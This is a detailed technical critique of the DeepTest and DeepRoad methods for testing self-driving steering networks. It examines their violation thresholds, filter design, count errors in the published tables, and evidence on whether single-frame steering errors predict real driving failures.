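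The changes are so large that they are hard to fit on DeepTest's scale. If both predictions lie within 25 degrees of straight ahead, they can differ by more than 40 only if each is more than 15 degrees from straight, on opposite sides. Few seed predictions can be that far out, because Chernikova and colleagues put about 70% of the Udacity labels within 3.75 degrees of zero on this scale, and Autumn follows the labels closely on unaltered frames. Yet the 10,239 snowy images over the 40-degree bound are almost half of all the frames. Unless these recordings contain far more sharp turns, either Autumn must often have predicted angles that the car can't steer, or the table's degrees are on a different scale.

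Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it's purely a convolutional network and, unlike Chauffeur, has no memory of earlier frames. The evidence for this is limited, because the details of Rwightman aren't public, which leaves only one model of each kind to compare. Autumn also uses more than one frame at a time, since computing optical flow requires at least two.

The optical flow itself may be the problem, though this is an inference that Zhang and colleagues didn't test. On a real road, the motion between frames forms a smooth pattern. DeepRoad's generator repaints each frame separately, and none of its training goals requires consecutive frames to match, so a patch of snow could change shape or jump sideways between frames. Each picture might look convincing, but the flow calculation would treat the flicker as motion, and Autumn's network would get a pattern unlike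 anything in its training data.

Haq and colleagues' results partly support this. On the real test footage, they measured a root mean squared error of 0.049 for Autumn and 0.092 for Chauffeur, so Autumn isn't simply a poor model. They then matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real footage that had similar steering angles. The average error differed by 0.027 for Autumn and 0.080 for Chauffeur between the real footage and the simulated drives. They suggest that Chauffeur may have overfitted to the texture of real images, and that Autumn's preprocessing protected it. A simulator draws successive frames of one consistent scene, so a change in texture doesn't necessarily disturb the optical flow.

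Autumn could still be the more fragile model even when the frames are consistent. The matched drives were all sunny. When Haq and colleagues generated 90 more varied scenarios, some with rain, snow or fog, Autumn's mean absolute error reached at least 0.1 in 37 of them, compared with 15 for Chauffeur. The scenarios also varied the roads and the traffic, so the weather may not be responsible. An average error of 0.1 is only 2.5 degrees on their scale, far less than a 40-degree jump.

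Flicker alone doesn't obviously explain the perfectly flat row either, because one might expect noisy flow to produce errors of many sizes, including some between 10 and 40 degrees. A mistake in the test setup, such as frames in the wrong order or the wrong pixel scaling, could also make Autumn's output useless. Running Autumn on real rainy video would help separate these explanations, because real rain doesn't have the generator's flicker.

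### DeepRoad's input validator

The published paper includes a second tool that the preprint doesn't have. It checks whether a camera image is similar enough to the training images for the network's prediction to be trusted. If it isn't, the system should tell the driver to take over instead of predicting an angle.

The validator passes each image through VGGNet, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, and uses the values from two of its layers to describe the image's content and style. It then reduces these values to three coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Similar images should end up close together. For each new image, the validator averages the distances to the 100 nearest of 600 randomly chosen training images, and rejects the image if the average is above a threshold.

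With a threshold of 2.5, DeepRoad's validator rejects all the real rainy images and 85% of the real snowy ones. It also rejects 21% of the sunny images, which come from the same Udacity footage that DeepRoad uses for its seed images. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold for illustration after plotting the distances, so these rates probably overstate how well the validator works.

The experiment may not measure weather alone. The sunny images come from Udacity's car, while the rainy and snowy ones come from YouTube. The preprint lists only one video for each kind of weather. A different camera, windshield or road could also put an image far from the training set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rainy and snowy images form tight clusters because such scenes have uniform textures, but frames from a single video would tend to cluster anyway. Sunny YouTube footage from another car would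 have been a useful control.

If the validator works as intended, a car that used it would hand control back to the driver in heavy rain and most snow, so DeepRoad's violations in those conditions would matter much less. The three tested models have no such safeguard, so the violations remain relevant for them. If the validator accepted most of the *generated* rainy images, that would be a reason to doubt that they resemble real rain. Zhang and colleagues ran it only on real images, so its rejection rate is unknown for the 5,279 rainy images for which Autumn's predictions violated the rule.

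## How the DeepTest counts change with the thresholds

DeepTest's counts depend on two thresholds, λ and the filter limit, whereas DeepRoad's depend only on the degree bound. Tian and colleagues highlight the 6,339 violations they found across the three models with λ = 5 and a filter limit of 0.03. They don't explain why they chose those values. With the same filter limit, the total is 39,690 at λ = 1 and 3,464 at λ = 10.

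### The filter

The filter is meant to remove transformations that change the correct steering angle, as a 30-degree rotation might. It is Equation 3 in the DeepTest paper:

$$|MSE_{(trans,param)} - MSE_{org}| \le \epsilon$$

The first term is the model's mean squared error on all the images from one transformation at one setting, such as rotation by 6 degrees. The second is its error on the original images. If the two differ by more than the filter limit, ε, DeepTest ignores every image from that setting.

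For example, Chauffeur has a baseline error of 0.06, so with a limit of 0.03 a setting passes if its error is between 0.03 and 0.09. Suppose, using made-up values, that the error is 0.08 when DeepTest rotates the images by 6 degrees and 0.15 when it rotates them by 30. DeepTest then counts every 6-degree image that breaks Equation 2, but no 30-degree image, however bad the prediction.

The filter applies only to the seven simple transformations. Tian and colleagues exempt rain and fog because the correct steering angle should stay the same in bad weather. They exempt guided search because each of its images combines several transformations, which the filter can't assess separately.

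The filter limit, unlike the tolerance, is the same for every model. A limit of 0.03 allows the error to rise by 60% for Rambo and 50% for Chauffeur, but only 30% for Epoch. Epoch, the least accurate model, therefore has the widest tolerance but, relative to its baseline error, the strictest filter.

### What the filter discards

A model's error can rise because the transformation changed the correct steering angle, or because the model steers badly even though the correct angle is the same. The filter doesn't distinguish between these cases. It discards images whose labels no longer apply, but also the transformations that most degrade the model's steering, which are the ones a tester would most want to know about.

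Fog is a good example. In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues measured Epoch's error as 0.10 on clear frames, 0.13 in rain and 0.18 in fog. The increase of 0.08 in fog is larger than any of the five filter limits they tried, which run from 0.01 to 0.05. Without the exemption, DeepTest would have ignored all of Epoch's foggy images. (If the printed errors are really roots, and the filter used true mean squared errors, the increase is only about 0.022, and fog would pass with a limit of 0.03 or more.)

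The same experiment suggests that the model was at fault, not the labels. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on its original training data plus 66% of the rainy and foggy images, and tested it on the rest. Its error in fog fell from 0.18 to 0.10, while its error on clear frames fell only from 0.10 to 0.09. With a gap of only 0.01 between them, the same fog would pass even the strictest filter. However, they split the images at random, which weakens this evidence. Neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so the retrained network had probably already seen most of the test scenes.

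The filter can also let through transformations it should remove. A network that always steered straight ahead would have the same error at every setting, so even a 30-degree rotation would pass.

The filter also makes zero counts hard to interpret. At λ = 5 and a limit of 0.03, Tian and colleagues list no violations for Chauffeur or Rambo when DeepTest rotates or enlarges the images. The two models may have handled these images well, or so badly that no setting passed the filter. The second explanation is plausible for enlargement, which runs from 1.5 to 6 times the original size. The paper doesn't list which settings passed or give any counts for simple transformations without the filter.

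### The counts at each threshold

The table gives the violations for all three models together. The five columns after λ are for simple transformations, at different filter limits.

| λ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,666 | 18,520 | 23,391 | 24,952 | 29,649 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 4,066 | 5,033 | 6,778 | 7,362 | 9,259 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 |
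| 3 | 1,396 | 1,741 | 2,414 | 2,627 | 3,376 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 4 | 501 | 642 | 965 | 1,064 | 4,884 (sic) | 4,884 | 997 | 872 |
| 5 | 95 | 171 | 330 | 382 | 641 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 6 | 49 | 85 | 185 | 210 | 359 | 4,063 | 516 | 764 |
| 7 | 13 | 24 | 89 | 105 | 189 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 34 | 45 | 103 | 3,391 | 174 | 668 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 19 | 56 | 3,070 | 111 | 637 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 23 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

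As with DeepRoad's counts, no column should rise as the tolerance widens, but the 0.05 column rises from 3,376 to 4,884. The preprint's 4,884 matches the fog count in the same row, so it is presumably a copying mistake. The true value must be between 1,064 (the count with a filter limit of 0.04) and 3,376.

At λ = 5, loosening only the filter limit from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the simple count from 95 to 641, a factor of 6.7. The same change multiplies the count by 1.9 at λ = 1 and by 34 at λ = 8. The filter matters more at high λ because only large errors still count there, and the settings that produce many large errors also raise the average error most, so a strict filter tends to remove them.

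### Why some columns fall much faster than others

With a filter limit of 0.03, raising λ from 1 to 5 removes 98.6% of the simple violations, 88% of those in rain, 51% of those in fog and 29% of those from guided search. Raising λ from 4 to 6 widens the tolerance by only 22% but cuts the simple count from 965 to 185. The fog count falls by 17% and the guided count by 12%.

This happens because the errors differ in size. The next table sorts all the violations at λ = 1 by squared error, as a multiple of the model's baseline error.

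| Squared error ÷ baseline error | Simple (limit 0.03) | Rain | Fog | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 71% | 57% | 28% | 11% |
| 2 to 5 | 28% | 31% | 23% | 18% |
| 5 to 10 | 1.4% | 11% | 18% | 19% |
| Over 10 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 31% | 52% |

Most simple violations are just outside the tolerance at λ = 1, so a slightly wider tolerance removes them. In guided search, over half the violations have a squared error more than ten times the baseline, and no λ in the table removes those.

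The filter explains part of this, because a group of images can't contain many large errors if its average error has to stay low. Markov's inequality, which limits the failures on unaltered frames, works here too. If a setting passes the filter, the model's mean squared error on those images is at most $MSE_{orig} + \epsilon$ (assuming that both equations use the same baseline). The share of them that violates Equation 2 must then be less than

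$$\frac{MSE_{orig} + \epsilon}{\lambda \, MSE_{orig}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon}{MSE_{orig}}\right)$$

With λ = 5 and a limit of 0.03, at most 32% of images can be violations for Rambo, 30% for Chauffeur and 26% for Epoch. Doubling λ halves these ceilings. Rain, fog and guided search have no such ceiling, so every image could be a violation.

Guided search also produces much stranger images, because it can alter the same image repeatedly. A single image can go through four or six transformations, possibly including a 30-degree rotation or a sixfold enlargement, and the human label may then barely apply to it. The guided column can therefore include the kind of image the filter is meant to keep out of the simple columns.

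Rain is also exempt from the filter, but its count falls by 99% between λ = 1 and λ = 10. DeepTest's rain evidently causes many moderate errors and few very large ones.

The counts in the simple column fall faster than one would expect even for unaltered frames. If a model's errors followed a normal distribution with a mean squared error equal to the baseline, 8% of the violations at λ = 1 would remain at λ = 5, and heavier tails would leave more. In the 0.03 column, only 1.4% remain. A normal distribution fits much better if the mean squared error on these images is about 55% of the baseline. This may be because DeepTest transformed easier frames than those used to measure the baseline, which would make the tolerance too generous. The seed images behind the violations had a mean squared error of 0.035, lower than any of the three models' baselines, which is weak evidence for this explanation.

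### Rambo in fog

Splitting the 6,339 violations by model shows where most of them come from.

| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 |

At λ = 5, Rambo has 4,112 violations in fog, or 65% of the total. Without them, the total would be 2,227. At λ = 10, the three models have 2,801 violations in fog. Chauffeur and Epoch together have 336 in fog at λ = 5 and can't have more at λ = 10, so Rambo must have at least 2,465, or 71% of all violations at that threshold.

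Tian and colleagues swap the weather figures in their text, giving 4,448 violations for rain and 741 for fog. The counts for the individual models add up to 741 for rain and 4,448 for fog, so the table is right. The text also gives 821 for guided search, but the total of 6,339 is correct only with the table's 820.

Rambo's foggy images would probably have failed the filter too. If its baseline error of 0.05 is correct, each violation at λ = 5 has a squared error of more than 0.25, so the 4,112 violations add more than 1,028 to the sum of squared errors. To pass even the loosest limit, Rambo's average squared error in fog would have to be at most 0.10, which would take more than 10,280 foggy images. Tian and colleagues don't report how many they made, but the contest's final test recording has only about 5,600 frames. Applying the filter to fog would probably have removed both Rambo's and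 Epoch's violations there, which make up two-thirds of the headline total.

DeepTest doesn't investigate why fog affects Rambo so badly. One possible reason is that Rambo's input is the difference between consecutive frames. A constant added to every pixel mostly cancels out when one frame is subtracted from the next, and Rambo has only 15 violations for brightness, compared with 97 for Chauffeur. But fog also reduces contrast, which makes the differences between frames smaller. DeepTest's contrast settings don't test reduced contrast because they multiply the pixel values by 1.2 to 3.0, which only increases it.

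The violations could also come from a flaw in the artificial fog. If Photoshop drew a slightly different pattern on each frame, subtracting the frames would leave some of that pattern in Rambo's input. Adding identical fog to consecutive frames would be a simple way to check. Flickering snow might similarly explain Autumn's results in DeepRoad.

The abstract of the DeepTest paper claims "thousands of erroneous behaviors" in conditions such as blurring, rain and fog. Tian (2021) repeats the figure in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software*. Neither abstract gives a threshold. The claim holds for the total, which is above 3,000 for every λ in the table. But blurring accounts for 41 of the 6,339 violations, and with a filter limit of 0.03, the simple transformations together produce more than 1,000 only when λ is 3 or less.

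### Violation rates

A count means little without the number of images tested. Tian and colleagues give image numbers for guided search, but they don't state whether the violations come from those same images. If they do, the rates at λ = 5 are:

| Model | Guided images | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 254 | 89 | 35% |
| Epoch | 221 | 65 | 29% |
| Rambo | 864 | 666 | 77% |

The combined rate is 61%, compared with 86% at λ = 1 and 45% at λ = 10. No count exceeds the number of images, so the figures are at least compatible. But the violations aren't independent, because the search started from only 100 seed images. Rambo has more than six violations per seed, and many of them may come from the same difficult frames.

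There were at least 4,112 fog images, since Rambo violated the rule on that many. If all three models received the same images, the violation rate at λ = 5 was at most 4.9% for Chauffeur and 3.3% for Epoch. Fog raised Epoch's mean squared error by 80%, but the model's tolerance, 17.7 degrees on the paper's scale, is so wide that its steering can get much worse on average without producing many violations. The counts give no comparable minimum for rain, but if Tian and colleagues added rain to the same frames they used for fog, Chauffeur's rate was at most 16%.

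For simple transformations, the paper describes one set of 7,000 images and another of 70,000. The counts can't come from the smaller set, because three models could produce at most 21,000 violations on it and the table has 29,649 at λ = 1 and a limit of 0.05. If they come from the larger set, there were 210,000 predictions, and the 330 violations at λ = 5 and a limit of 0.03 are about 0.16% of them. The rate among images that passed the filter would be higher, but calculating it requires knowing which settings passed. ARiSE-Lab provides scripts that generate transformed images and record the models' predictions, so rerunning them could provide the missing information.

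The larger set also gives new evidence about whether Tian and colleagues mislabeled the baseline errors, reporting root mean squared errors as mean squared errors. Suppose they did, and that DeepTest used the roots by mistake in both equations. With a filter limit of 0.01, Chauffeur's images could pass only if their root error was at most 0.07, which is a mean squared error of 0.0049. That is 0.082 times the 0.06 that Equation 2 would use as the baseline. The same ratio is 0.072 for Rambo and 0.121 for Epoch. The three ratios add up to about 0.275, so with 70,000 images per model, the squared errors, each divided by its model's baseline, could total at most about 19,200.

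An image that still violates the rule at λ = 3, for example, has a squared error of more than three times the baseline value, and it is counted in each of the first three rows of the table. The sum of the 0.01 column is therefore a minimum for the total squared error, in multiples of the baseline value. That sum is 21,789, which is over the maximum of 19,200.

So if the simple counts come from the 70,000 images, DeepTest can't have used root mean squared errors in place of mean squared errors in both equations. It might have used them in Equation 2 alone, but that seems less likely. If the printed figures are root mean squared errors, as the released code suggests, this makes the narrower tolerance more likely. For Chauffeur at λ = 5, that tolerance is 3.4 degrees rather than 13.7.

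## Does a violation show a driving error?

Tian and colleagues write that many of the errors DeepTest finds "lead to potentially fatal crashes". To get from a violation to that conclusion, they need four assumptions:

1. The human label of the seed image is still the right steering angle after the alteration.
2. The model's average error on unaltered frames is a safe basis for the tolerance.
3. One tolerance suits every frame, whether the road is straight or curved and the car slow or fast.
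4. A large error on a single frame affects where the car goes.

DeepRoad similarly assumes that snow or rain should not change the predicted steering angle, that a single bound in degrees suits every frame, and that a large change in the prediction would affect how the car drives.

### Whether the old label still applies

Tian and colleagues concede that the old label is sometimes no longer correct, as after a 30-degree rotation, and the filter doesn't remove every such case. Two of the false alarms they show come from geometric changes. DeepTest had shifted one image by 50 pixels in each direction and sheared the other.

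Shifting the image to the right makes the road appear farther right, as it would from a car that had drifted left. The correct response is to steer right. But the human driver was in the middle of the lane and had nothing to correct, so a network that steers right produces an angle farther from the human label.

Engineers train networks to steer back when the car drifts off course. For example, in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) recorded drives in which the car nearly left the track, to teach their networks how to recover. A network that learned this well could violate DeepTest's rule by steering correctly.

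Shear has a similar effect because it slants the lane lines. DeepTest's strongest setting tilts a vertical line by 45 degrees, which can make a straight road seem to veer to one side.

However, few of the 6,339 violations at λ = 5 depend on these changes. Translation accounts for 56, shear for 23, rotation for 13 and scaling for 10, or 102 in total. Guided search adds 820 from images that may combine geometric changes with other kinds. Even if all these labels were wrong, they would affect only 922 violations, or about 15%.

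The other 5,417 come from changes in rain, fog, blur, brightness and contrast, which don't move the road in the image. The old label should still be right for these images, unless the change obscures the road so much that nobody could tell from the picture how to steer.

### Whether the model's average error is a safe basis

A less accurate model has a wider tolerance, so it should have fewer violations than an equally fragile model with a smaller baseline error. At first sight, the totals at λ = 5 fit this prediction very well.

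| Model | Baseline error | All violations | Without fog | Without fog and guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 0.10 | 393 | 258 | 193 |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 1,092 | 891 | 802 |
| Rambo | 0.05 | 4,854 | 742 | 76 |

Rambo is the most accurate of the three models and has 12 times as many violations as Epoch, the least accurate. But the tolerance isn't the only possible cause. Fog accounts for 85% of Rambo's violations, perhaps because of how Rambo compares consecutive frames. Without fog, Chauffeur has the most violations. Guided search also produced more than three times as many images for Rambo as for either of the other models, which gave Rambo more chances to fail. Excluding both fog and guided search, Rambo has the fewest violations. With only three models, the totals can't show how much the tolerance matters.

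Rambo's narrower tolerance isn't the main reason for its high counts, because they stay high when it has the same tolerance as Epoch. Both models are allowed a squared error of up to 0.50 when λ is 5 for Epoch and 10 for Rambo. At those settings, Rambo has at least 2,465 violations in fog, compared with Epoch's 135. In guided search, Rambo has at least 443 violations at λ = 10, because all three models together have 597 and the other two can't have more than 154. If those violations come from the 864 images that the search produced, Rambo's rate is at least 51%, compared with 29% for Epoch.

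The tolerance matters much more for Chauffeur in rain. At λ = 5, Chauffeur has 650 violations and Epoch has 64. Chauffeur's limit would match Epoch's 0.50 at a λ of about 8.3. All three models together have 174 rain violations at λ = 8, so Chauffeur would have at most 174 with Epoch's tolerance, and the gap between the two models would shrink by at least four-fifths.

These comparisons assume that DeepTest used the baseline errors as reported. If it used their squares instead, Chauffeur would need a λ of about 13.9 to match Epoch's tolerance and would have at most 63 violations in rain, one fewer than Epoch. Rambo would need a λ of 20, outside the range Tian and colleagues report, so the reason for its high counts would be less certain.

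A good argument for basing the tolerance on the model's own error is that it allows for the errors the model makes even on clear frames, without anyone having to decide how accurate steering must be.

For a violation to mean danger, somebody has to decide how accurate the model needs to be. DeepTest bases its tolerance on the baseline error, which measures how accurate the model is, and that may be far from how accurate it needs to be. If engineers retrained Epoch and halved its baseline error from 0.10 to 0.05, the tolerance would fall from 17.7 to 12.5 degrees. If the model's miss on one foggy image fell from 16.8 to 13.7 degrees, DeepTest would count a new violation even though the model steered better in the fog.

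### One tolerance for every frame

DeepTest applies the same tolerance on tight bends and highways, at any speed. But the sideways drift from a steering error grows with the square of the speed. If a car with a 2.8-meter wheelbase is on a straight road with its front wheels 1 degree off, after one second it will have drifted about 0.3 meters to the side at 36 km/h, and about 2.8 meters at 108 km/h.

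Drivers slow down for sharp bends, so it makes sense to allow larger errors there. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested a measure of this kind, the thresholded relative error. It is the share of frames on which

$$|\hat{a} - a| \ge \alpha |a|$$

where $a$ is the expert driver's steering angle and $\hat{a}$ is the network's. With α = 0.1, a miss of 1 degree is just large enough to count when the expert steers 10 degrees, but a miss of 0.1 degrees is enough when the expert steers 1 degree.

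Codevilla and colleagues compared several such measures with how well networks actually drove in a simulator. The thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.64 with the share of trips completed, while the mean squared error had a correlation of 0.39. All the correlations here are absolute values, since a larger error should go with worse driving. They also varied six design choices, such as the amount of training data, one at a time in each of two simulated towns. The network with the lowest relative error drove best in 10 of these 12 comparisons, and the network with the lowest mean squared error drove best in 6.

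This supports a tolerance that depends on the road, but surprisingly, weighting the errors by speed didn't help. One possible reason is that the expert drove at a constant 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed down only for turns. The weighting therefore mainly reduced the importance of errors in turns, where the networks may have been most likely to crash.

The relative rule is too strict on straight roads, where the expert's steering angle is close to zero and almost any difference from it counts as a violation. One network completed 96% of its trips in the first town but exceeded the 10% limit on 89% of the frames recorded there. A measure can still be useful for ranking networks even if most of the frames it counts are harmless.

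A simpler option is to set separate tolerances for different kinds of scene. Stocco and colleagues describe thresholds that test engineers choose based on their knowledge of straight roads, bends and weather conditions. DeepTest could similarly compute separate baseline errors for straight and curved stretches, although a model that handles bends badly would then get a wider tolerance there.

A tolerance that catches only very large errors may not need to be so precise. If Chauffeur's tolerance really is 13.7 degrees at the front wheels, any violation is serious at ordinary driving speeds. But DeepTest would then pass errors of several degrees on the highway, where they are most dangerous.

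### The manual check

Tian and colleagues manually checked the violations at λ = 5 and a filter limit of 0.03 for false alarms, cases where the network's steering was safe. The table shows how many of the violations in each group were false alarms.

| Model | Simple | Rain | Fog | Guided search | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 14 of 129 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 135 | 0 of 65 | 14 of 393 |
| Chauffeur | 5 of 152 | 12 of 650 | 6 of 201 | 3 of 89 | 26 of 1,092 |
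| Rambo | 8 of 49 | 11 of 27 | 28 of 4,112 | 43 of 666 | 90 of 4,854 |
| All | 27 of 330 | 23 of 741 | 34 of 4,448 | 46 of 820 | 130 of 6,339 |
| Rate | 8.2% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 2.1% |

The overall rate of 2.1% is low, but it rises to 4.6% without the images for Rambo in fog. The rate may also differ widely among the simple transformations, but Tian and colleagues don't divide the 27 false alarms by transformation. If all 27 came from translation, shear, rotation and scaling, about 26% of the violations for those four would be false alarms.

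Tian and colleagues judged 11 of Rambo's 27 violations in rain to be safe. Rain doesn't move the road, so the human label should still be right, and it's hard to see how a prediction could be safe if it missed that label by more than 12.5 degrees at the front wheels. That is Rambo's tolerance if we take the baseline errors at face value. The judgments would make more sense with a tolerance of 2.8 degrees, which follows if DeepTest used the squares of those errors. But eleven images are weak evidence, and the judgments could be wrong.

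Tian and colleagues call the check "subjective and approximate". All of them reviewed the images and agreed on the false alarms, but they had built the tool and presumably knew that it had flagged every image they saw. They don't define safe steering or report how often they disagreed at first. A still image can't show how fast the car is going or how the network would steer on the next frame. It would have been better to give outside judges a mixture of violations and passes without telling them which was which.

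The 2.1% rate applies only to these settings. It is weak evidence about the 39,690 violations at λ = 1, many of which are much smaller misses.

The check also can't show how many real errors DeepTest missed, because Tian and colleagues examined only violations. With the same filter limit, 33,351 predictions break the rule at λ = 1 but pass at λ = 5. If, hypothetically, one in ten of those were dangerous, DeepTest would have found 6,209 real errors and missed at least another 3,335. Checking a random sample of passes would give an estimate of how many it missed.

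### The errors on violating images

Tian and colleagues also compare the mean squared error of the violating images (0.41) with that of their seed images (0.035). They report that the difference is statistically significant and conclude that the violating images are more likely to show faulty behavior.

But most of this difference follows from how DeepTest selected the images. Every violation has a squared error greater than λ times the baseline error, so the average over a model's violations must exceed that too, whatever the value of λ. The significance test doesn't solve this problem, because DeepTest selected one of the two groups for its large errors and then tested whether that group's errors were larger.

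The error on the seed images is low, at 0.035. It would be high if the model had already steered badly on those frames, so the low error suggests that the alterations changed the predictions and that most violations weren't just errors the model had already made.

The larger error on the violating images doesn't show that the changes to them were dangerous. Suppose a tester leaves the images alone, adds a random number to each prediction, and keeps only the predictions that end up far from the human label. These will have a much larger mean squared error than the original predictions for the same frames. The tester would get the same pattern as Tian and colleagues without learning anything about how the network steers in rain or fog.

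A fair test needs an outcome that played no part in selecting the images, such as whether the car leaves its lane.

### From one frame to the car's path

The effect of a steering error depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a car is traveling at 54 km/h on a straight road with its front wheels 3.4 degrees off, the narrower estimate of Chauffeur's tolerance at λ = 5. If the error lasts for one frame (a twentieth of a second), it turns the car by slightly less than 1 degree, and the car drifts about 24 centimeters to the side over the next second if nothing corrects its direction. If the error lasts for a full second, the car moves about 2.4 meters to the side and leaves its lane.

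An open-loop test can't distinguish these cases from a single frame, because the next image comes from the human's drive regardless of what the network predicted. A network that controls the car may correct its mistake or make it worse.

In DeepTest's favor, real fog lasts much longer than one frame, and a network that steers badly on one foggy image may well do so on the next. Tian and colleagues could have strengthened this argument by reporting how many violations were on consecutive frames and whether the errors were in the same direction.

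To study how average error relates to driving quality, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, using between 0.2 and 80 hours of data. The networks controlled only the steering, and an expert program handled the accelerator and brake. Each evaluation consisted of 25 trips with other cars and pedestrians. The main results come from a town and weather that weren't in the training data.

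The correlation of 0.39 between mean squared error and the share of trips completed means that, in a straight-line fit, the error accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success. Codevilla and colleagues calculated the correlation after discarding the half of the networks with the worst errors. Discarding them probably lowers the correlation because the remaining networks are more alike, but a tester usually has to choose between reasonably good networks.

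The correlation rose to 0.77 when they also measured errors on images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. These images show roughly what a car's front camera would record after the car turned off course, so they test whether the network can recover. DeepTest's shifted and rotated images might have tested this too if Tian and colleagues had changed the labels to match.

Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. On the recorded frames, both often missed the expert's angle, but the one that crashed made one large error in a turn. A brief mistake can cause a crash and hardly change the average error, so the average is a poor basis for deciding what is safe. This supports DeepTest's focus on large individual errors.

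In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Haq and colleagues ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same 50 scenarios, which they generated at random in the commercial simulator PreScan with varied roads, traffic and weather. The network failed an open-loop test if its absolute error, averaged over all the images in the scenario, was 0.1 or more, which is 2.5 degrees on DeepTest's scale. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and failed if the car strayed about a meter or more from the center of its lane.

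Autumn failed the closed-loop test in 46 of the 50 scenarios and Chauffeur in 41. The open-loop test missed 22 of Autumn's failures and 17 of Chauffeur's. In one scenario, the error on every image was under 1 degree, but the car ended up more than 1.5 meters from the center of its lane. Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors adding up over time. At λ = 5, DeepTest would have passed all of those images, even with its narrowest tolerance of 2.8 degrees on the same scale.

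Each model had a large average error in 24 scenarios, and it failed the closed-loop test in all of them. This isn't very surprising for Autumn, which drove acceptably in only four scenarios. Even if the two tests were unrelated, there would be about a 6% chance of this result. For Chauffeur, which drove acceptably in nine, the chance would be only about 0.1%.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Haq and colleagues added a third model, Komanda, and ran more than 700 scenarios in total. They looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which the open-loop test alone would be enough. They found no condition under which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71%.

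In their replication with a small car, Stocco and colleagues argue that Haq and colleagues' method hid many of the errors. A car may drive well for most of a scenario and go wrong only at the end, so averaging errors over the whole scenario understates the ones that matter. The labels were also unreliable because they came from the simulator's autopilot, which followed a different path from the network's and saw different images.

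To test this, they trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small radio-controlled car, the Donkey Car, around an 11-meter track, and others to drive a simulated copy. They made the networks fail by adding noise, blur, artificial weather and other corruptions to the camera images during the drive. For each model and setting, they compared 18 runs in which the car left the track with 18 in which it didn't.

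They averaged the error over only the last three seconds, or 63 frames, before the car left the track. They labeled each frame with the human driver's steering angle for the most similar training image from the same part of the track. They kept the limit of 0.1. They also repeated the whole-scenario method on their simulated runs.

| Test | Model | Low error, drove safely | Low error, failed | High error, drove safely | High error, failed |
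|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haq, whole scenario | Autumn | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| Haq, whole scenario | Chauffeur | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| Stocco, simulated, whole scenario | Autumn | 18 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Stocco, simulated, whole scenario | Chauffeur | 18 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Stocco, simulated, last 3 seconds | Autumn | 18 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Stocco, simulated, last 3 seconds | Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Stocco, physical, last 3 seconds | Autumn | 14 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
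| Stocco, physical, last 3 seconds | Chauffeur | 13 | 0 | 5 | 18 |

(For the physical Chauffeur, Stocco and colleagues print 2 and 16 for the failed runs, but their column totals and text imply 0 and 18.)

With the three-second window and the new labels, the open-loop and closed-loop results agree in 94% of the simulated runs for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. For the physical car, they agree in 83% and 86%. Averaging over whole scenarios misses 20 of the 36 simulated failures, while the new method misses 2. This is good evidence that large errors often occur just before a car leaves the road.

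These runs are weaker evidence that a large error on an altered image predicts a failure. Every run with corrupted images failed and no run with clean images did, so a high error might show only that the images were corrupted. The runs lack an important case, in which a corrupted image changes the network's prediction a lot but the car stays on the track. A false alarm in DeepTest would look like this.

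Stocco and colleagues also knew where each car had left the track, so they could choose the three seconds before that point, but DeepTest has no such information. Because they averaged 63 frames, even perfect agreement wouldn't show that one bad frame matters.

The runs with the physical car provide some direct evidence of false alarms. Of the 43 runs with a high error, 9 (21%) had no failure. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.1% from DeepTest's manual check, because the images, tolerances and definitions of failure are different. But it shows that a car can drive safely even when its network's steering differs from the human driver's by a fairly large amount.

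Stocco and colleagues examined the causes of Autumn's four false alarms. In one, the human driver had come out of a bend too fast and was correcting the car's path, while the network steered almost straight, as drivers usually did on that kind of road. In another, the human took a right-hand bend at about 10 degrees, while the network turned the wheels as far as they would go, about 16 degrees. In a third, the network began to turn left a few frames before the human did. A human label records one driver's choice at one moment, and the network had learned a different but workable driving style.

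*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) returned to the question with more demanding drives, evaluating 82 models on 36 CARLA routes that averaged 1.5 kilometers and included complex traffic. Its main measure of driving quality, the Driving Score, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

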